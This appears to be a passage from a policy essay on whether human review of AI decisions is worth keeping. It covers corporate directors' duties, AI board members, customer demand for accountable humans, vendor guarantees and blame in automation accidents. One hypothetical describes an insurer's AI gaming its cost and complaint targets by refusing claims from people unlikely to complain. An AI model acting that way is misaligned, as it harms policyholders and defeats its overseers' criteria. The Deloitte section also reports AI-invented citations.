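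In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a telecoms company had promised its chief executive, James Donald, that he could leave with a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. A shareholder put the payment at about $20 million and argued that the directors would never dare to overrule Donald. Under a test that dates from 1956, a board has abdicated if an arrangement removes in a very substantial way the directors' duty to use their own best judgement. The Delaware Supreme Court found no abdication, because the board could still overrule Donald if it was willing to pay, and the company was large enough to afford it.

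By that standard, the insurer's board could probably let an AI system settle claims by itself, because it could take the authority back. But taking it back may become harder. Once the insurer has dismissed claims handlers and those who remain have forgotten how to decide a claim, switching off the AI would mean not deciding claims at all. A board that delegated lawfully could therefore move towards abdication without making another decision.

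A later case, *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), concerned a contract that required the board of an investment bank to get the founder's written consent before taking 18 kinds of action. Vice Chancellor Laster, the trial judge, held that the consent requirements covered nearly everything the board could do and so violated section 141(a). The bank argued that the founder could only block decisions. Laster replied, quoting the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, that "the power to review is the power to decide". A board that could act only when its AI system agreed would be in much the same position as the bank's board.

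Delaware's legislature responded quickly by allowing companies, from 1 August 2024, to sign such contracts with current or future shareholders without changing their charters. The state's Supreme Court then reversed Laster's decision on 20 January 2026. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court ruled that the shareholder had sued too late, nearly ten years after the contract, and did not decide whether the terms were valid. According to a summary on Mondaq, the delay mattered because the company could have put the same terms in its charter, so the court regarded them as open to challenge but not automatically void.

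The new statute covers only contracts with shareholders, so a board cannot use it to delegate its judgement by contract to a software vendor. But a founder who holds a veto under a shareholder contract could ask an AI model when to use the veto, because the rule that directors must be human does not apply to a shareholder's adviser.

Directors can also approve some actions in advance. Delaware lets them sign a consent that takes effect if a specified event happens within 60 days, unless they withdraw it first. A board could perhaps approve an acquisition on condition that its AI system values the target above a set figure, in which case the valuation would determine whether the directors' decision took effect.

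### Relying on what the AI reports

Directors who take advice but make the decision themselves can still be held liable if they don't examine the advice. In 1980 the board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, well above the market price. In a meeting of about two hours, the directors heard a 20-minute presentation by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and saw neither the contract nor a study of what the company was worth. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves. The defendants settled for $23.5 million.

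A board that approved a merger on a chatbot's recommendation after a similar meeting would look much like Trans Union's. *The Delaware Way*, published by the State of Delaware, explains that courts consider how much time directors had, what they read and how critically they read it.

Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on an outside person whom the company chose with reasonable care and whose expertise the director reasonably trusts. An AI-kept ledger might well count as a record. An AI's opinion on a merger is harder to fit into these categories, because software is not an officer, an employee or a person. In an article on Mondaq, the firm Outside General Counsel therefore argues that directors must rely on the people who use and validate the AI, not on its output alone.

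A board has a legal reason to keep a human between itself and an AI system. If the finance chief presents the AI's forecast as her own report, the directors gain a defence against personal liability that they might not have if they read the forecast directly from the system. The defence holds even if she corrected nothing, provided the directors reasonably believed that she had checked the forecast.

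The defence has limits. Trans Union's directors said they had relied on Van Gorkom's presentation, but the court rejected that defence because he knew little about the deal and they had asked him almost nothing. An officer who reads out an AI's conclusions without understanding them is in a similar position to Van Gorkom.

### When AI does the watching

Most problems in a company never come before the board as a decision. Delaware law covers these through directors' duty of oversight, named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a system that reports problems to them, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore it. A claimant must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a claimant to win on.

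In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), however, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim against the board of Blue Bell Creameries go ahead. Contaminated ice cream from the company had killed three people in 2015. The court allowed the claim because the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, even though food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. Decisions on insurance claims are about as important to an insurer, so if an insurer automates them, its board would be unwise to go without reports on how often the system is wrong.

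In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera considers companies that use AI for monitoring, for example to filter internal complaints. He argues that this changes the evidence but not the legal standard. Directors don't need to understand how the model works, but they should be able to show that someone tested it, that they reviewed its performance and that there was a way to report problems to the board. If the model misses something, directors receive no warning, so they have not consciously ignored one.

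Directors may, however, receive signs that the monitoring has failed. Suppose the AI normally passes 40 serious complaints a month to the board, and the number falls to four while the regulator's count of complaints doubles. Matera calls such signs "second-order red flags" in *Algorithmic Oversight*. A board that saw both figures and did nothing would be at some risk of liability.

Awkwardly, a board would be safer from liability if it never asked for the regulator's figure. Matera expects AI to leave more detailed records of what directors knew, which could help claimants. But in 2025 Delaware limited the documents that shareholders can usually demand before suing, mainly to formal ones such as minutes and board papers. Management may therefore be able to withhold the logs that would show the monitoring had failed.

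### Supervision in England and Australia

Section 173 of the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They may take advice but must decide for themselves. The section makes an exception for directors who act as the company's constitution authorises, so shareholders could perhaps add a rule requiring the board to follow its AI system. The directors would still owe separate duties to promote the company's success and to act with reasonable care, and following a bad recommendation might breach both.

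The leading English cases on delegation followed the collapse of Barings bank in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had lost £827 million while reporting large profits from supposedly almost risk-free trading. Ron Baker, an executive responsible for that business, never understood where the profits came from. The High Court held that directors may delegate tasks and trust the people who do them, within reason, but must still supervise those people and know enough about the business to do so. It disqualified Baker and two other executives from serving as directors for several years, and Baker lost his appeal.

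The *Barings* case is a useful precedent for AI because the warning sign was good news. The judgments suggest that if a new claims system cuts payments by 30% and complaints don't rise, the board should find out how the system did this before congratulating the claims director.

Australia has gone further on the review of company accounts. In 2007 two companies in the Centro shopping-centre group published accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers had prepared the accounts and PwC had audited them, but in *ASIC v Healey* (2011) Justice Middleton held that each director still had to read and understand the accounts and compare them with what he already knew about the company. When the directors complained about the volume of paper they received, the judge replied that a board can control the information it gets.

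A director who reads only an AI's two-page summary of the accounts would fail that test, however good the summary. The judge declared that Centro's non-executive directors had broken the law but did not fine or ban them.

### AI systems with a place on the board

A few companies have announced AI board members anyway. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, gave a place on its board to VITAL, an algorithm that assessed biotechnology companies. According to Fergana News, VITAL could vote on investments alongside the other members. It was never legally a director, and the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later described it as an observer. But he also said the board had agreed to make no investment that VITAL didn't support, which would have given it a veto and so more influence than most directors.

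International Holding Company (IHC), a large listed group in Abu Dhabi, was more cautious. In February 2024 it introduced Aiden Insight, which the technology company G42 built with Microsoft. IHC said Aiden would attend board meetings as a non-voting observer. Fortune (2024) reported that its work includes risk assessment and compliance monitoring. According to IHC, a 2025 version gave the board recommendations on rising tax and finance costs. Legally, Aiden's recommendations are advice, and the directors remain as responsible as before.

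In the boldest experiment, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of the state's holding company, Samruk-Kazyna, in September 2025. The company has $96 billion in assets, and the government is its only shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) described SKAI as an independent member "with voting rights", trained on the board's decisions since 2008.

The legality of the AI's seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, a Kazakh fund, is doubtful. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakhstan's company law allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund replied that a special law lets its shareholder elect the board. Ospanov answers that the special law covers who elects directors but not who is eligible.

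He also wonders who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports that SKAI took part in six of seven meetings in 2025 and that the board met in person only five times, so SKAI must have taken part in at least one written vote. A person presumably had to submit its ballot, although Kazakh directors may not delegate their functions.

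A lawsuit is still unlikely. Only a shareholder, or a director who missed or opposed the vote, can challenge a board decision there, and the government, which elected SKAI, is the only shareholder. Ospanov nevertheless advises investors to ask for a written promise of compensation if a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part.

The fund's descriptions of SKAI have since become more modest. SKAI joined as an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* does not count it among the fund's four independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft Hong Kong listing document for the fund's railway company, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis".

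SKAI's vote probably matters little. The board decides by simple majority, and the fund's 2025 report lists seven human members. If all seven vote, SKAI can change the result only by turning a four-to-three win into a tie. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never see them. Whoever writes them has some influence over a vote without being publicly responsible for it. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Kazakhstan's president criticised ineffective boards at the fund. He was complaining about years of failed reform, so this is not evidence against SKAI in particular, but a year with an AI member had evidently not solved the problem.

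### Should the law allow more?

Courts seldom second-guess directors' decisions. In Delaware, the business judgment rule protects a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that this deference makes sense only while directors make the decisions themselves. If AI replaces the directors' judgement, they write, the rule protects "abdication". They also worry that the EU AI Act's documentation requirements could reduce oversight to keeping complete records without anyone thinking about the decisions.

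A less strict approach would let boards delegate decisions but keep control of the criteria. John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller's 2020 essay on "self-driving corporations" points in this direction, since they expect the law to focus on the goals that people set for a company's software in advance. But criteria leave things out. If the insurer's board tells its AI to minimise costs while keeping complaints below 1% of claims, the system can do well on both by refusing claims from policyholders who never complain. The board would learn this only by looking at individual refusals, so it has to check some decisions to keep control of the criteria.

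Others would relax the rules on who can govern a company. Bainbridge and Todd Henderson have proposed letting companies hire a firm to serve as their board, which would mean dropping the requirement that directors be human. Such a firm could use as much AI as it liked, though they were not writing about AI. If the law made the firm hold enough capital, shareholders would have a defendant with assets and a reputation. Martin Petrin went further in 2019 and foresaw a single program doing the work of all the directors, which would make it much less clear whom shareholders would sue.

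Directors might one day have a duty to use AI. Florian Möslein, a German law professor, raised the possibility in 2018, and existing law offers a basis for such a duty. *Van Gorkom* requires directors to consider the important information reasonably available to them, and the tugboat owners without radios lost their case even though almost no one else in their trade had radios either. If AI can read all 25,000 of the insurer's disputed claims overnight, a board that reads only 50 may begin to look careless.

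Such a duty could make directors reluctant to disagree with the system. A director who follows the AI's advice and approves a bad acquisition can say that the whole board considered the best analysis available, whereas one who wrongly overrules it leaves a written record of the advice they rejected. The business judgment rule ought to protect a director who overrules the AI for good reasons, but that director still has more to explain than one who agrees with it.

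### Boards that approve what the system proposes

Board review costs little compared with the losses it can prevent. Suppose nine directors each spend three hours on a proposed acquisition, at $500 an hour. The review costs $13,500. When a bad acquisition would lose $50 million, the review pays for itself if it stops one bad deal in about 3,700 proposals. An AI system would have to be extremely reliable before a company saved money by dropping that review, whereas careful review of ordinary claims stops being worth its cost at a much lower level of AI reliability. Competition is more likely to push companies to drop board review because of the delay than because of the cost, if rivals can close a deal before the board can meet.

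The calculation is different for an individual director, who saves three hours, or $1,500, by approving the AI's proposal unread. If the director might have to pay $1 million personally for doing so, that risk alone justifies reading the proposal only when its probability exceeds about one in 670. The real risk is probably far lower. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or legal costs with their own money.

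Delaware has deliberately kept that risk low. The year after *Van Gorkom*, it let companies adopt charter clauses that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have one. A director who skims an AI's proposal and approves it is careless at worst, so under such a clause shareholders could recover nothing from that director even if they proved gross negligence. Insurance covers much of the remaining risk, although some insurers now exclude AI claims from directors' policies.

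English and Australian law does not let a company's charter excuse directors from liability for negligence. Public authorities in both countries can also ask a court to ban a director, as British authorities did after Barings Bank collapsed, and neither a charter clause nor insurance can spare the director from serving the ban. This gives directors a stronger reason to read what they approve, but such cases usually follow a collapse or a scandal, so a board whose AI makes moderately bad decisions for years may never face one.

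The rules therefore do more to keep people on boards than to make those people decide anything. A board that wanted to do more than approve its AI system's recommendations could ask to see the options the system rejected, and have someone outside the system argue for one of them. None of the Delaware, English or Australian authorities requires this. If the AI presents a single recommendation with well-organised reasons, and the directors discuss it for an hour and record their questions in the minutes, a Delaware court would very probably defer to their judgement, even if they had never rejected a proposal.

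## Customers who want someone answerable

A company might also keep human review because its customers will pay for it. In the insurer's case, customers would have to pay $19.60 more per decision for careful review to beat a rubber stamp at an error rate of 1%. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would have to pay $48 more per decision for careful review to match having no reviewer.

The family with the burst pipe wants the insurer to decide the claim correctly. If the insurer gets it wrong, they want to explain the problem to somebody, find out whose fault it was, and get the money for the ruined floor. A customer who asks for "a human" could mean any of these.

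| What the customer wants | What could provide it | Must a person approve each output? |
|---|---|---|
| The right decision | Careful review or more accurate software | Only if the person catches errors that cheaper checks miss |
| A person to talk to | Staff who answer questions and complaints | No |
| Someone to blame | A named manager or the company itself | No |
| Compensation | A company with money, or its insurer | No |

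### What people say they want

For the Mills Review, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 British bank customers in April 2026 about AI services with increasing autonomy. According to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 36% would probably or definitely use an AI that only made recommendations, 30% one that asked permission before each action, and 20% one that acted alone within limits they had set. The last figure matches the claim in *The Mills Review* that one in five adults are already open to AI making decisions for them. Only 4% said they would definitely use the AI that acted alone, and 68% said they probably or definitely wouldn't.

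In the version that requires permission, the customer gives it, not a bank employee. The result therefore shows that many people want control over their own money, but not that they want a professional to check the AI.

Yonder also found that 67% of people were greatly concerned about being left unprotected if something went wrong, 62% about costly mistakes, and 59% about being unable to discuss their needs with a real person. When people chose up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI, 32% picked clear rules to protect them, 30% a record of accuracy, and 22% an easy way to opt out or reach a human. The twelve options did not include a professional who checks the AI's advice.

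Legal customers have similar expectations. In *AI in Legal Services*, Keating and Gosling (2026) report research for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. They asked 1,000 people to imagine a free AI assistant for employment rights. If they had a complaint, 66% would expect to speak to a human, and another 23% would expect a chatbot.

People also expected more from tools they paid for, especially compensation. In 70% of responses, they expected a paid tool to offer it usually or always, compared with 55% for a free one. The gap for accuracy was smaller, at 11 points. One workshop participant would use only "a company that backs up the AI". Another, imagining a tribunal case lost through bad AI advice, expected to be "looking for someone to blame". But participants also treated some human oversight as a condition of using AI for legal help,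 so a promise of compensation alone would not have satisfied all of them.

A company that offers real protection may get little credit for it, because customers who think they are already protected have no reason to pay extra. In the FCA's survey, only 40% of people knew they had no formal route to redress after taking investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Among those who already used AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believed they had one.

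### What people pay for

Patients seem to value a human more than most customers do. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, showed 3,000 American adults pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. A clinician's presence made people 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Software better than a specialist added 33 points compared with software worse than a general practitioner, but only 13 points compared with software as good as a general practitioner, which is less than the clinician added.

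All the visits cost the same, however, so the experiment did not measure what people would pay. It also did not show whether people wanted a clinician to correct the diagnosis, to explain it or to be someone they could blame. Cancer patients also tend to want both a doctor and AI. In one study cited in *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, 166 of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by a doctor alone or by AI alone.

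Some experiments do include prices. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 review, found that people would pay between 8 and 26 cents for each 1% increase in diagnostic accuracy. The insurer's specialist raises accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, which is worth at most 13 cents at those prices. People may value accuracy more highly for a large insurance claim, but 13 cents is far less than $19.60. The review also found that people would pay up to $79 for less uncertainty about a decision. Patients could therefore pay far more for a reassuring signature than the errors it prevents are worth, and a signature given without checking the decision might reassure them just as well.

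Two studies of financial advice found little sign that people value it more when it comes from a human. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants offered an average of 1.0 game coins for AI advice without an explanation and 1.8 for advice with one. They offered more for a human expert than for the unexplained AI, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found no general preference for a human adviser in participants' trust or investment choices, although they thought the human slightly more dependable.

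What people say about human work may also differ from how they spend their own money. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a market in computer games with 1,025 participants, who paid real money for the games they chose. People working with an AI coding agent designed some of the games, and AI alone designed the others. In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 37 cents for the human-designed games and 47 cents for the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be chance.

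Buyers in that market evidently did not pay for human involvement as such. But a bad game only wastes a minute, so they did not need anyone to blame or to compensate them. A closer test would let people pay to have a person check a real tax return or insurance decision.

The tax market comes close to testing whether customers will pay for someone answerable. Intuit sells its TurboTax software on its own or, for a higher price, with help from a tax expert, who can also prepare the whole return. The expert services brought in about $2 billion in its 2025 financial year, roughly two-fifths of its consumer tax revenue. Many people will therefore pay for a human when a mistake could be expensive. But the price covers advice, reassurance and preparation as well as checking, so it doesn't show how much they would pay for a signature alone.

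### What business customers ask for

Large customers can write their demands into contracts, and the demands that governments have published are mostly for disclosure. The UK government's *PPN 017* suggests that public buyers may require suppliers to declare when they will use AI to deliver a service. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, drafted a clause in March 2026 that would make contractors identify their AI systems within 30 days of winning a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). A revised proposal in June added protections for contractors, including written notice and a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

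The Australian Government Solicitor's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) describes terms that require a supplier to get the buyer's approval before using AI in its services, check the accuracy of the output and keep detailed records. A supplier of custom-built AI systems must also make sure people can oversee them effectively. A buyer may need the records most after a project ends, but Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* points out that the supplier has to provide them only while it is using AI for that buyer.

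Banks, by contrast, may insist on a human partly because they want someone to pay for losses. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports the Mills Review's view that a financial firm will probably require human confirmation at each step of a transaction if it can't establish who pays for losses caused by somebody else's AI agent. The Review regards these confirmations as friction that firms have an incentive to remove. A bank could drop them if the agent's developer agreed to cover the losses.

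### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, then found that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

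Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used AI to complete citations and summarise a legal case. Deloitte accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte had apologised without telling it that AI was the cause. On 8 September it demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because the report fell below professional standards and Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

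Deloitte repaid about 22% of a contract that CFO Dive put at roughly A$440,000. It also corrected the references, rewrote the case summary and recorded the agreed use of AI in the report's methodology, but it did not change any findings or recommendations. The names of Deloitte's staff are blacked out in the letters, so the public learned which firm was answerable but not which person.

The risk of a penalty that size could justify the cost of careful checking. If the report had 150 citations and a reviewer at A$300 an hour took five minutes over each, checking them all would cost A$3,750. That would be worthwhile if skipping the check led to such a refund more than once in 26 reports. But an outside academic, not the department, found the errors, and did so in a published report. Most consultants' clients keep their reports private.

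In December 2025, after the refund, the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Losing that place could have cost Deloitte far more than the refund.

The government also planned new rules for consultants. The Australian Government's *Appendix A* set the end of 2025 as the target for requiring suppliers on two consulting panels to declare any planned use of AI. New contract clauses were to follow in early 2026. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Australian Public Service AI Plan 2025*, these clauses would make clear that consultants are responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. The Deloitte case probably doesn't explain all of this, since the model clauses on approval and accuracy checks came four months before the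 report. The new terms make the firm answerable but don't say that a named person must approve each page.

### Guarantees in place of a signature

Some vendors already answer for automated decisions that nobody checks. Riskified, which sells fraud detection to online shops, uses machine learning to approve or decline orders. If it approves an order that turns out to be fraudulent, it reimburses the shop. Suppose orders average $100 and one approved order in 500 is fraudulent. The expected loss is 20 cents per approved order, while a person who spent two minutes checking each one at $30 an hour would cost $1. The shop has no reason to want that person if Riskified covers the loss for less than $1 an order. But the guarantee gives nothing to an honest shopper whose order the model declines.

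Intuit promises to pay any penalty and interest that result from a calculation error in TurboTax, including for customers who never consult an expert. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the output, and to pay if they lose. Customers must leave Microsoft's safety filters on, but they don't need a person to approve the output.

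Other promises are narrower. The software company Intercom charges for its customer-service agent, Fin, only when Fin resolves a query. The fee started at 99 cents, so waiving it doesn't cover the damage if Fin gives a customer expensive bad advice. A query can also count as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, as someone might well do after getting a confident wrong answer.

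Vendors have mostly offered guarantees where failures are easy to count and each has a limited cost, as with fraudulent orders and tax penalties. Wrongly refused insurance claims are harder to guarantee against, because the family that filed the claim may never discover the error and the damage may keep growing. Liability-as-a-service would extend these guarantees to harder cases, but many developers' contracts still leave customers with those losses. If no company that can afford the loss will accept it, a customer has more reason to insist on careful review before the decision takes effect.

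### When only a person will do

When a duty is personal, a promise of compensation can't replace the person who owes it. A company that sues its insurer over a ruined warehouse may need an expert witness to explain why the pipe burst. In England, the expert must sign a statement of truth and can be punished for contempt of court for signing a false one without honestly believing it. The other side can also cross-examine the expert about how they reached their opinion. An AI can draft the report and its developer can guarantee the result, but the company still needs a person who can sign the statement and be cross-examined.

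A person or organisation that owes a personal duty doesn't always have to do the work itself. A hospital could owe a patient a non-delegable duty, like a lawyer's duty to check a brief, while software did much of the work. But a client who hires a particular barrister for her judgement is paying for the barrister to exercise it herself, and can object if she leaves it to a chatbot.

Punishment also has to fall on a person where a fine would not be enough. A customer may not trust a start-up's guarantee if its founders can close the company and start another. Banks that lend to small companies often deal with this by asking a director to guarantee the loan personally. The director then has a strong reason to run the company carefully but doesn't approve every payment. An AI start-up's customers could ask its founders for a similar guarantee, which would make the founders personally liable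 without requiring anyone to review the output.

People who want to be heard also need a human, but usually after the decision has been made. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always speak to a human.

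Meeting this demand costs much less than signing off on everything. Careful review of the insurer's 25,000 disputed claims a year costs $1.5 million. If one in 20 of those policyholders asks to speak to someone and each conversation takes an hour at the same wage, the insurer spends $75,000. But the person who takes the call must be able to reopen the claim. A sympathetic employee who can only repeat the AI's decision can't get a family the money to repair a floor damaged by a burst pipe.

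## How blame falls on the person who signs

A company that promises its customers an accountable person can give them an employee who had very little influence over the decision, such as the claims handler with twenty seconds per claim. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that automation often separates responsibility from control in this way. As a machine takes over the work, control moves to its designers, its managers and the software, while responsibility stays with the nearest human operator. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

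### Reactor operators and airline pilots

Elish begins with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

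Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found problems throughout the plant, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. The operators did make it worse, but managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had left out the gauge that the operators needed.

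In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left two junior pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The nose was soon so high that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever he lowered the nose, as he needed to do to recover, the computer accepted the readings again and the warning returned. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

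Aviation rules encouraged blaming the pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. If it gives that time and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault under these rules. A developer could similarly argue that claims software worked correctly if it marked a draft "low confidence" and passed it to a handler, even if the handler had only twenty seconds to review it.

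Blame sometimes falls on the machine and its maker instead of the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so the technician gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it before the public heard about it. A reviewer who signs is in a worse position than those technicians, because the signature suggests that the reviewer had a real chance to stop the error.

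Elish writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. A few famous accidents also can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, and police said she was streaming a television show. Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking whenever that software was driving. Within days, as Elish recounts, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

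In 2019 prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Federal crash investigators had named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to keep its safety drivers alert. The company had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

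Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because watching the road was her job and she wasn't doing it. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly, and only she got a criminal record. Uber did reach a financial settlement with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash.

### Tesla's share of the blame

In a later case, a jury put some of the blame on the manufacturer. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes how George McGee drove his Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour in April 2019. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

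In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, the driver, 67%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Because the jury put most of the blame on the driver, Tesla avoided about $86 million in compensatory damages, but the punitive award was more than twice that amount.

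The verdict was a surprise. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) had expected such lawsuits to fail. Tesla tells drivers in its manuals to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times, even when they use a feature called Full Self-Driving. Its contracts refer to those manuals and limit its liability. It had also won two jury trials in 2023 by blaming drivers. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so they had never agreed to any terms with Tesla.

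Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. The Chamber, which represents American businesses, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million, and Tesla would still owe $170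 million in total.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who use AI

Because most lawsuits settle before trial, researchers often study blame by describing an imaginary case to members of the public. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

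*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and extended it to Germany. It included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts leave the decision to juries.

| Average rating of the doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
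|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised the standard dose, doctor accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI advised the standard dose, doctor rejected it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| AI advised an unusual dose, doctor accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI advised an unusual dose, doctor rejected it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, which went against both the AI and ordinary practice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, Americans in 2020 rated a doctor who gave the standard dose instead slightly lower than one who followed the AI. In the later samples the two ratings were statistically equivalent. Following ordinary practice therefore gave the doctor little protection once an AI system had advised against it.

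These results complicate Elish's argument, because people were fairly lenient towards doctors who followed AI advice that turned out to be harmful. However, neither experiment measured blame towards the hospital or the developer, so the blame may have moved to them or disappeared. Participants also heard no expert witnesses. Opinions may be changing too, since the American penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7.

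### Radiologists who disagree with the AI

Disagreeing with AI looks riskier when the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants blamed the radiologist more if an AI system had found it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had missed it too.

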